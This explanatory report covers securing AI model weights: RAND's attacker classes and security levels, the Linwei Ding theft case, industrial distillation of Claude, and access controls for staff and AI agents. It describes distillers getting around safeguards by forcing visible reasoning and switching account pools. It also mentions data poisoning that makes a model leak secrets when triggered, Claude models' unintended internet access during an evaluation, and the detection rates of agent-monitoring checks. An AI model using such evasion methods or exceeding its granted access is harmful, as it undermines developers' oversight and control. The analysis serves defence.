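# Securing AI model weights and supply chains: access controls, outside dependencies and independent assessment

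## What is being protected, and from whom?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, has billions or trillions of them, and nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. They are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model, and the company that trained it cannot monitor or limit that use. Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their rivals therefore keep their best models' weights secret and sell access through an interface. The customer sends text, the company's machines run the model, and the customer receives only the answer.

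Weight security means stopping people from copying or altering a model's weights without permission. Most of its methods come from ordinary information security, as does the old problem that no developer controls everything it relies on. Training a model takes outside software and data, chips, cloud services and contractors. These make up the supply chain, and a weakness in any of them can give an attacker a way in. Developers also have to decide whom they are defending against. A control (a technical or organisational safeguard) that stops a lone hobbyist may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, so a company's security can only be judged against a particular attacker. Specialists use the term "threat model" for a statement of which attackers, with which means and aims, a system should withstand.

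### The weights, and what a thief gains

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence, and its weights take up terabytes. Developers of closed models rarely publish the exact size, so the clearest figures come from companies that release their weights. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers), in July 2026. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

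Kimi K3's weights take up little more than half a byte per parameter because Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The previous generation used close to a full byte per parameter. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured 958.52 gigabytes for 1 trillion parameters. So the parameter count nearly tripled in a year while the file grew by about 60 percent. For closed models there are only estimates. Bojie Li of Pine AI tested how many obscure facts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could recall and inferred a size of about 9.7 trillion parameters, but the analyst Alan D. Thompson gives the 90 percent interval as 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, the weights would take up between 1.6 and almost 29 terabytes.

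The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they are the product of everything a developer has put into a model, including computing power, data and years of research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model has to pay for all those inputs again. According to RAND, a thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computing power to run it. The weights may reveal the architecture, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

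The release of Kimi K3 gives a rough indication of whether a thief could run stolen weights, since it gave outsiders a complete copy of the model. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens. These companies had help that a thief would lack, because Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure alongside the weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Still, a competent firm can clearly run someone else's trillion-parameter model.

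The developer also can't supervise how a stolen copy is used, because filters, usage logs and account bans run on the developer's own machines. The model may still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

The value of stolen model weights is less obvious than it was in 2024, because anyone can now download a very good model for free. The research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026. The lag is longer for cyber abilities, at six to seven months according to the October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A criminal who only wants to use a capable model unmonitored has little reason to steal one. The case for guarding the weights therefore depends largely on what the newest models can do that free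 ones cannot, and on attackers who would value a lead of some months, such as a state or a competitor. The average lag compares released models, so it probably understates what someone would gain by stealing a model still in testing. The lag will stay short only as long as some developers keep releasing near-frontier weights.

### Research insights and other secrets

Besides the weights, attackers may target a developer's source code, training data and credentials. An intruder can copy the code that runs the training, or change it without being noticed. Training data is valuable where the developer paid to produce it, though much of it comes from the public web or commercial vendors and was never fully under the developer's control. Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and the digital tokens that programs use to identify themselves, have little value in themselves but give access to everything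 else. RAND's 2024 study acknowledged that a developer's code, data and architecture also need protection, but left them out of its scope.

Two years later, RAND returned to one of the omissions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new way of cleaning data, a tuning step after the main training, and a trick that makes a finished model run faster. Such insights matter a great deal to the pace of the field. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models roughly every eight months.

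Insights are harder to guard than weights, mainly because they are small and researchers have to know them to use them. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, ban them from laptops, and let staff use the model through software that doesn't give them the file. But a technique ends up in researchers' code, slides, chat messages and memories. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design on which most language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Outsiders can also infer parts of a design from a model's answers and response times.

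Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of stealing insights, most of which carry over from the theft of weights. The six new ones include watching an office from outside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and hiring former employees for what they know. Filming a monitor is at best a preliminary step towards stealing a terabyte of weights, but it may capture a whole training trick. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This hinders research much more than locking up a file does.

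The evidence here is the judgement of a small panel of twenty specialists, ten of whom took part in person in San Francisco in May 2025. RAND converted their yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale, so small differences between the scores deserve little weight. The panel agreed that people are the main weakness but split over physical defences such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Participants from the intelligence world mostly thought these defences essential against states, while some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

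Stolen weights and stolen insights also suit different thieves. Anyone who can rent the hardware can use stolen weights at once. An insight is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a laboratory that has them can apply it to every model it trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Stealing it before publication would not have given the thief a model to run, but could have improved every model the thief trained afterwards. A developer might reasonably protect its weights against intelligence services and its insights only against opportunists, or the reverse, depending on which attackers it expects.

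### Tampering, and models that are open on purpose

Model weights need protection from tampering as well as theft. Copying them violates their confidentiality, but the developer still has the model it tested. If someone alters the weights, violating their integrity, the developer may be running and selling a model it never tested. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* warns that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, at the extreme, dangerous.

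Theft and tampering call for different controls. Limiting how much data can leave a network slows a thief but does not prevent a small malicious edit. A digital fingerprint computed from the file can reveal that edit, though not whether anyone has copied the file. Tampering can also be a means of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report a worry among security staff at frontier companies that an attacker could poison training data so that the finished model gathers insights and leaks them when triggered. Both RAND studies mainly concern confidentiality, and the 2024 study excludes training-data poisoning on the ground that it is rarely part of a weight theft. A developer that does well on RAND's scale has therefore addressed theft but only partly addressed sabotage.

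Confidentiality no longer matters once a developer publishes a model's weights. RAND noted that there is then no point in securing particular copies. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked third on the evaluator Artificial Analysis's tests when it appeared, Xinhua reported. The two models ahead of it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were both closed. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The remaining control is a licence, which restrains only people who respect it. Moonshot's licence requires large businesses that sell access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Integrity still matters as much as before, and to far more people, because everyone who downloads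 K3 depends on getting the file that Moonshot published.

"Open" and "closed" describe a particular set of weights at a particular time, and the same company may hold both kinds. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of a firm customising an open base model into a closed product. Any model is secret until its maker publishes it, and publication cannot be undone. RAND advised deciding before publication whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

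### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the terms in which companies, governments and assessors now discuss weight security come from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, among them national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and combined what they heard with published evidence. The result was a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

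- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system, for instance by way of a forgotten copy
- methods specific to AI, such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and so copies ability without copying weights
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping
- physical entry
- the supply chain
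- bribing, pressuring or planting people

The researchers included an attack vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. A few entries at the top end therefore rest on reports that outsiders cannot check.

RAND sorted attackers by skill, money and time into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by its ability to stop the corresponding class.

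| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops both |
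| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: plausibly stops most of them |

RAND's definition of SL5, on the last line, is more tentative than the others. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart such operations, whereas the definitions of the other levels use "likely". The SL5 Standard, a later document, attempts to specify what SL5 would require. OC4 operations need not be rare, because RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred operations of that size a year.

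OC3 groups gangs of professional hackers with insiders, who misuse legitimate access out of malice, under coercion or because somebody has deceived them. An insider may have no hacking skill and no budget. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, the threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 could stop most freelance hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled researcher.

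How much the attacker's class matters depends on the method. A zero-day is a software flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, which means that keeping software up to date doesn't protect against it. RAND's experts put the chance that a single operation could find and exploit one at 20 percent at most for an amateur, 20 to 40 percent for a professional opportunist, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate and more than 80 percent for both classes of state operation. The largest increase is between the opportunist and the syndicate, where one person's weeks of work become a team's months. The attacker's class matters less for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access, because even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. The chance of seizing a data centre by military force is 20 percent or less for every class except OC5,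 the more capable class of state operation.

These figures assume an average technology company with no more than SL1 protection, and they describe the most capable attackers in each class. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so 60 to 80 percent is not the chance that a syndicate steals a model. A complete theft usually combines several attack vectors. The scores are also two years old. RAND marked the attacks whose nature it thought could change very rapidly, and did not include zero-day discovery. That judgement probably no longer holds, because anyone can now download a model with the cyber abilities that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If the scores for OC1 and OC2 were right in 2024, they are probably too low today.

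RAND used the scores to build the levels, placing each control against a given vector at the lowest level whose attacker scored above the minimum. The experts then adjusted the lists of controls over several rounds. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it. For each level, RAND published a benchmark listing the measures it considered the minimum for a system of that kind.

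Each security level is defined by the class of attacker a system can defeat, and its benchmark lists measures for getting there. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes systems that "roughly achieve" each level. A developer can complete the SL3 list and still leave a hole that a syndicate would find, or skip an item and cover the same risk another way. When a company announces that it has reached SL3, someone still has to test whether its security would stop an OC3 attacker.

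The upper levels are also less certain, because RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but agreed much less about states. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a threat model based only on public cases will be too optimistic. There was even less direct evidence about weights. In 2024 RAND could identify one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably a second. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against companies on its soil.

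## Have model weights or other secrets been stolen?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reported no known case of model weight theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. US authorities pressed two large accusations over AI secrets in 2026, one against a Google engineer and one against Chinese AI companies, and neither concerned weights. But people have leaked weights, an intruder has read OpenAI's internal discussions, and rivals have copied much of what models can do without accessing their weights.

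### Leaked weights and a break-in at OpenAI

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown notices but could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The leak required no break-in, because every approved researcher had a complete copy and any one of them could leak it.

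Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a compressed version of one of its older models appeared online under another name. Within days, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both cases were unauthorised copying, so the claim that no weights have ever been stolen can be true only if "stolen" refers just to break-ins.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so no weights were taken.

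OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders could not check until a newspaper revealed the hack more than a year later.

### The Google engineer

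The prosecution of Linwei Ding is much better documented. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card for fast communication between machines, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

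According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. In late December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It then searched the records of his network activity and discovered the uploads, about nineteen months after the first one.

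A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025, and on 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Espionage charges, unlike theft charges, require that link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, and a commercial company in China does not count as the Chinese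 government.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count carried a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the startup programme that had funded it and three related firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

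The courts have, for now, confirmed that Ding stole from his employer and rejected the claim that he knowingly served a state. The finding of theft matters more for developers. Ding had legitimate access as an employee, which puts him in RAND's OC3 class, and he needed no hacking skill. His sentence is also unlikely to deter anyone who expects to build a company on what they steal.

### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

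Training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model is a legitimate method. Companies routinely do this with their own models, usually to get a smaller and cheaper version. The dispute is over companies that secretly do it with a competitor's model, against the terms of use.

In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of distilling AI models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government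 awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

Anthropic published its first findings in February. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes further campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories and gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
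| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's total works out to more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active for the whole three months. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't see the account records behind its attributions. The agencies' warning broadly supports Anthropic's account, although the two differ in places.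 According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies list Claude Fable 5 among 18 US models that Moonshot distilled, while Anthropic says the Moonshot traffic it caught went mostly to its Opus models.

Controls on access to the weights can't stop any of this, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which every paying customer gets. A company could secure its weights against the most capable intelligence service and still have its model's abilities copied this way. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven, got part of its data without querying Claude, by buying transcripts from vendors, who had them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations.

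Developers therefore need other defences, and Anthropic lists several. It looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, because the distillers worked through resellers running thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It runs classifiers (programs that sort requests) to spot extraction attempts, and it can demand proof of identity. It also hides most of the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material for training a student model, and shows customers a summary instead. Alibaba adapted by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

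Keeping a model off sale to the general public does seem to prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it restricts in this way, although people did use Mythos Preview without authorisation. Most developers can't withhold the models they rely on for revenue. Better safeguards on one model may also just lead attackers to switch to others. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

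The distiller ends up with a different model, which has its own weights and architecture. It learns from the original only through the answers collected, so abilities that those answers do not exercise may transfer poorly or not at all. The distiller also has to supply a capable student model, the chips to train it and engineers who can use the data. Someone who stole the weights would have the original model, including any abilities the developer had withheld from customers. How much a distillation campaign gains is hard to measure from outside, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, and it probably varies with the skill being copied and the laboratory copying it.

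Anthropic says that a model distilled from Claude does not inherit Claude's protections against misuse. It also reports that in its own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because general reasoning is useful in those subjects too.

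Whether to call this theft is partly a legal question. The agencies say the companies violated the US developers' terms of use, which is different from breaking into a computer. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing the same developers for allegedly training on their work illegally.

### Does no known theft mean no theft?

Theft of model weights is hard to notice because copying a weight file leaves the original in place, and the model goes on serving customers as before. The only traces are indirect, such as a login at an odd hour or an unusual flow of data, and they will be missed unless someone is looking for them.

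Companies often don't look for theft, or they look too late. Google, one of the most capable technology companies in the world, took well over a year to find Ding's uploads. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a group with suspected links to China that kept its access to some North American research networks for more than a year. Attackers also have a motive. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the security firm CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked hackers and thought AI capabilities were a likely target. But that figure is a share of the intrusions CrowdStrike attributed to states, and it doesn't show that any of them reached a model's weights.

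A victim that does notice a breach may keep quiet, because disclosure can alarm customers and investors and show the attacker what the defenders know. OpenAI, a leading developer, kept quiet about its 2023 intrusion. RAND's interviewees said that most top-level state operations stay secret anyway.

On the other hand, a thief would want to use a stolen frontier model, and that would be hard to do without anyone noticing. If a company started selling a model that wrote, reasoned and made mistakes exactly as Claude does, customers and rivals would compare the two. People discovered the Mistral leak this way within days. A thief also can't wait long for attention to fade, because free models catch up within months.

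Moonshot's conduct partly weakens and partly supports this argument. Over one ten-day period it passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and Anthropic believes the customers thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic found out because the requests reached its servers. If Moonshot had been running a stolen copy on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no such record, and the customers would apparently not have noticed. So a stolen model may be easier to pass off than the argument assumes. But a company that already had Claude's weights would have had little reason to maintain 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach it, unless it lacked the chips to run the model. Chinese laboratories' effort on distillation is therefore modest evidence that they do not hold the current weights, though it does not help establish whether an intelligence service has stolen them and shared them with nobody.

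The lack of public reports is more reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. If someone gave a theft probability *p* before looking at the public record, and such a theft had probability *q* of becoming public by now, then finding nothing should lower the probability of a theft to *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). For illustration, if *p* is 20 percent, the 20 percent falls to about 2 percent when *q* is 90 percent, but only to about 15 percent when *q* is 30 percent.

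Criminals and commercial rivals generally have to sell, publish or openly use what they steal. An intelligence service could run a stolen model on its own closed networks and would have strong reasons to hide the theft. The lack of publicly reported thefts is therefore decent evidence that no criminal or competitor has stolen a frontier model, but weak evidence about whether the most capable states have.

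## How do developers limit who can reach the weights?

Linwei Ding's job at Google gave him access to the files he took. An AI company can't avoid that danger by locking everyone out, because somebody has to train the model, test it and keep it running for customers. It can only limit how many people have access to the weights, what they can do with them and how long their access lasts.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to try a new way of compressing its best model so that it costs less to run. This section describes the controls in the order the researcher would meet them. Most of them come from a list of ten in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's periodic account of its most serious risks and its defences against them.

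### Narrow interfaces and few copies

Most requests for access to a model's weights should be refused because, as RAND noted in 2024, few uses need free read access to the whole file. A colleague who wants to know how well the model answers medical questions can send it questions through an internal version of the customer interface. Someone who wants to adjust its behaviour can submit training examples to a system that runs the training and saves the new weights in the same protected store. These interfaces accept only a few kinds of request and never return the file.

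Compression is a harder case because the method has to read the weights to change them. The researcher could submit her code and let the company run it on the machines that hold the weights. But the code could also try to send the weights elsewhere, so someone would have to inspect the code and whatever it returned. The company might instead decide that she needs direct access to one copy.

Each copy of the weights needs its own protection, and copies accumulate easily on customer-facing servers and research machines, in backups, and as snapshots saved during training. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent for a company with five copies and about 39 percent for one with fifty. Real risks are not independent, because the same administrators and software manage many of the copies, so this calculation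 shows that more copies raise the risk but not by how much.

Adding passwords helps much less. A third password on the main store does not protect a copy that an engineer left on a test server. Passwords also tend to be compromised together, because an employee types all of them into the same laptop.

However, a company with customers can't keep just one copy of its weights. Anthropic offers its models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it has to protect weights in data centres that other companies run.

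### From login to decryption

The researcher logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret number and never reveals it. The login page sends a random challenge, the browser adds the page's real web address, and the key signs the two together. The company's server then checks the signature. If a criminal lures her to a fake login page, any signature they get is for the wrong address, so the server rejects it. Passwords and texted codes lack this protection, because she can type them into the fake page and the criminal can use them on the real one within seconds.

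The key does not protect her after login, when malware could steal the token that keeps her laptop's session open. Anthropic therefore accepts logins to systems with weights only from devices it manages and has approved, and those devices run only software from a pre-approved list. The list can block malware however it arrives, but it does little to prevent the misuse of ordinary programs, such as the notes application that Ding used, which would probably have been on any such list.

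Once inside, the researcher should see only what her task requires, a rule called least privilege. Her account might let her read one version of one model on one group of machines. Companies find this rule easier to set than to keep, because people change projects and rarely ask to have their old permissions removed. If access expires, nobody has to remember to remove it. A researcher with permission for a week has to justify a second week. Anthropic also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, so that a thief can't use a stolen login for long.

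Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, so one stolen account or one corrupt researcher is not enough to reach them. This is called multi-party authorisation. An administrator who could change the software that enforces this rule without a second person's approval could switch the rule off, so those changes need a second person too. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the shared codebase, a Claude model checks whether each change matches its description, and automated tests confirm, for example, that two machines that should not exchange data cannot.

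However, people who approve many requests can become careless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users approved something they should have refused. People also presumably think harder about a colleague's request for model weights than about a program's request to run a test. Still, an employee who approves thirty requests a week is likely to start approving them without reading them. This is another reason to keep most work on narrow interfaces, which keeps requests for the weights rare enough to get proper attention.

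Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Anthropic separates its internal networks so that an intruder in a less sensitive one can't easily reach the weights, and its cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area. It also limits how fast data can leave.

Developers encrypt the stored weights, so someone who steals the disk can't read them without the decryption key. A separate service holds that key and releases it only to approved machines. Developers therefore have to guard a short key and the machines that may use it, rather than terabytes of data.

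But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, because the chips need the real values to calculate each word of an answer. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. The server therefore decrypts the weights into its chips' memory, and on a machine that serves customers they stay there around the clock. Anyone who fully controls that machine can in principle read them, unless the hardware prevents even the operator from doing so, which is the aim of confidential computing.

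All of these steps should leave records in a central log that neither the researcher nor her approver can edit. Anthropic collects its logs in one place and uses software to look for unusual patterns. A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time, and in Ding's case nobody at Google did. In a newer case, described by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

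A log can also be missing when a control fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors who rate Claude's answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That failure did not involve weights, but a company's weight controls could also fail without leaving anything in the log.

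### When the employee is the danger

Most of the controls described so far stop someone who pretends to be the researcher. They do much less if she wants to steal the weights, if somebody is threatening her family, or if a caller has convinced her that he works in the security department. Companies address these risks with insider-threat programmes, which combine checks on staff with limits on what any one person can do.

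Screening starts before hiring, with checks of identity, work history, references and conflicts of interest such as a stake in a competitor. A private company can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government does for a security clearance, and privacy and discrimination law limits what it may ask. AI companies recruit from all over the world, and treating nationality as a warning sign would be unfair to nearly everyone affected. The company would also lose good researchers and miss local employees with debts or a grudge.

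People also change after they join. To catch Ding at hiring, a screener would have had to predict his conduct about three years ahead. Later checks might have found his outside ventures. Many employers require staff to declare outside work, but a thief can choose not to.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, and it does not depend on judging anyone's character. The engineer who writes the access rules does not approve requests, the administrator of the decryption keys can't log in to the servers that hold the files, and the people who read the logs don't report to the people whose actions are logged. A thief would then have to look for an accomplice, which is risky.

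Requiring a second person's approval is hard for small teams, because the same few engineers may run everything. Even at larger companies, an engineer may need access to fix an overnight failure before a second person is awake to approve it. Companies usually provide an emergency override that grants access immediately, alerts several colleagues and leads to a review the next day. If a company uses the override every week, the approval requirement offers little protection.

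Monitoring employees is the most contentious part of limiting access, largely because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest people over a year. It will flag about 30 honest employees and probably the thief. Investigators can't tell them apart at first, and if they handle the cases clumsily, about 30 honest people will learn that their employer suspected them of a crime.

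Employees who feel watched may move their conversations to private devices that the company can't see. They may also hide mistakes, which is dangerous when an employee has been deceived, because a company that hears about a bad link or a strange phone call within minutes can often still contain the damage. Monitoring can also discourage whistleblowers, since on monitoring software, gathering evidence of wrongdoing looks much like gathering trade secrets. Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them, but a promise not to retaliate does not by itself make a report anonymous.

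Requiring approval for access also slows research. A researcher who waits half a day for approval before each of forty experiments loses twenty working days. Her manager will then press for broader and longer permissions, and the company will probably grant them, because it can see the delay but not any theft the approvals prevented. It therefore seems more sensible to monitor the weights closely than the staff. Few people have any reason to open the files, so an unusual read stands out, and the company can catch it without reading anyone's messages.

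It is hard to tell from what AI companies publish how far they follow this approach. Anthropic says its security monitoring covers malicious insiders as well as outside attackers, but none of the ten controls it lists concerns hiring or screening.

### Programs and AI agents with access

Programs open the weights far more often than people do. A server loads them when it starts, a training job reads and rewrites them, and a backup system copies them. Each program identifies itself through a service account, which has credentials like a person's, but nobody is there to touch a hardware key or explain the access to a colleague. Developers therefore make these credentials short-lived, tie them to particular machines and limit them to a single kind of action. Each account also needs an owner. Otherwise it will stay active after its project ends, and an attacker who finds its credentials in an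 old configuration file can use them until someone notices.

Anthropic's rule about network locations is especially useful because it is meant to stop stolen credentials from working on an attacker's own machines. It does not help against an intruder who is already inside the approved network.

AI agents are harder to restrict. An agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next step, and it often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. Unusual behaviour is harder to spot in an agent than in a service account, which does the same thing every day, because an agent's behaviour varies with the task. An agent can also start further agents. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine.

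In February, Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in how it supervised such agents. Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command that is not on the user's approved list, but users' review of these requests appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Most users also let it change code without asking. As a second check, another Claude model reviewed at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software discarded the common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

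In tests on staged attacks, the reviewing model caught 91 percent of 187 subtle cases, 98 percent of 46 cases from one outside group and all 37 from another. The tests left out the software that discards false alarms, which could also discard an alert about a real attack before a person sees it.

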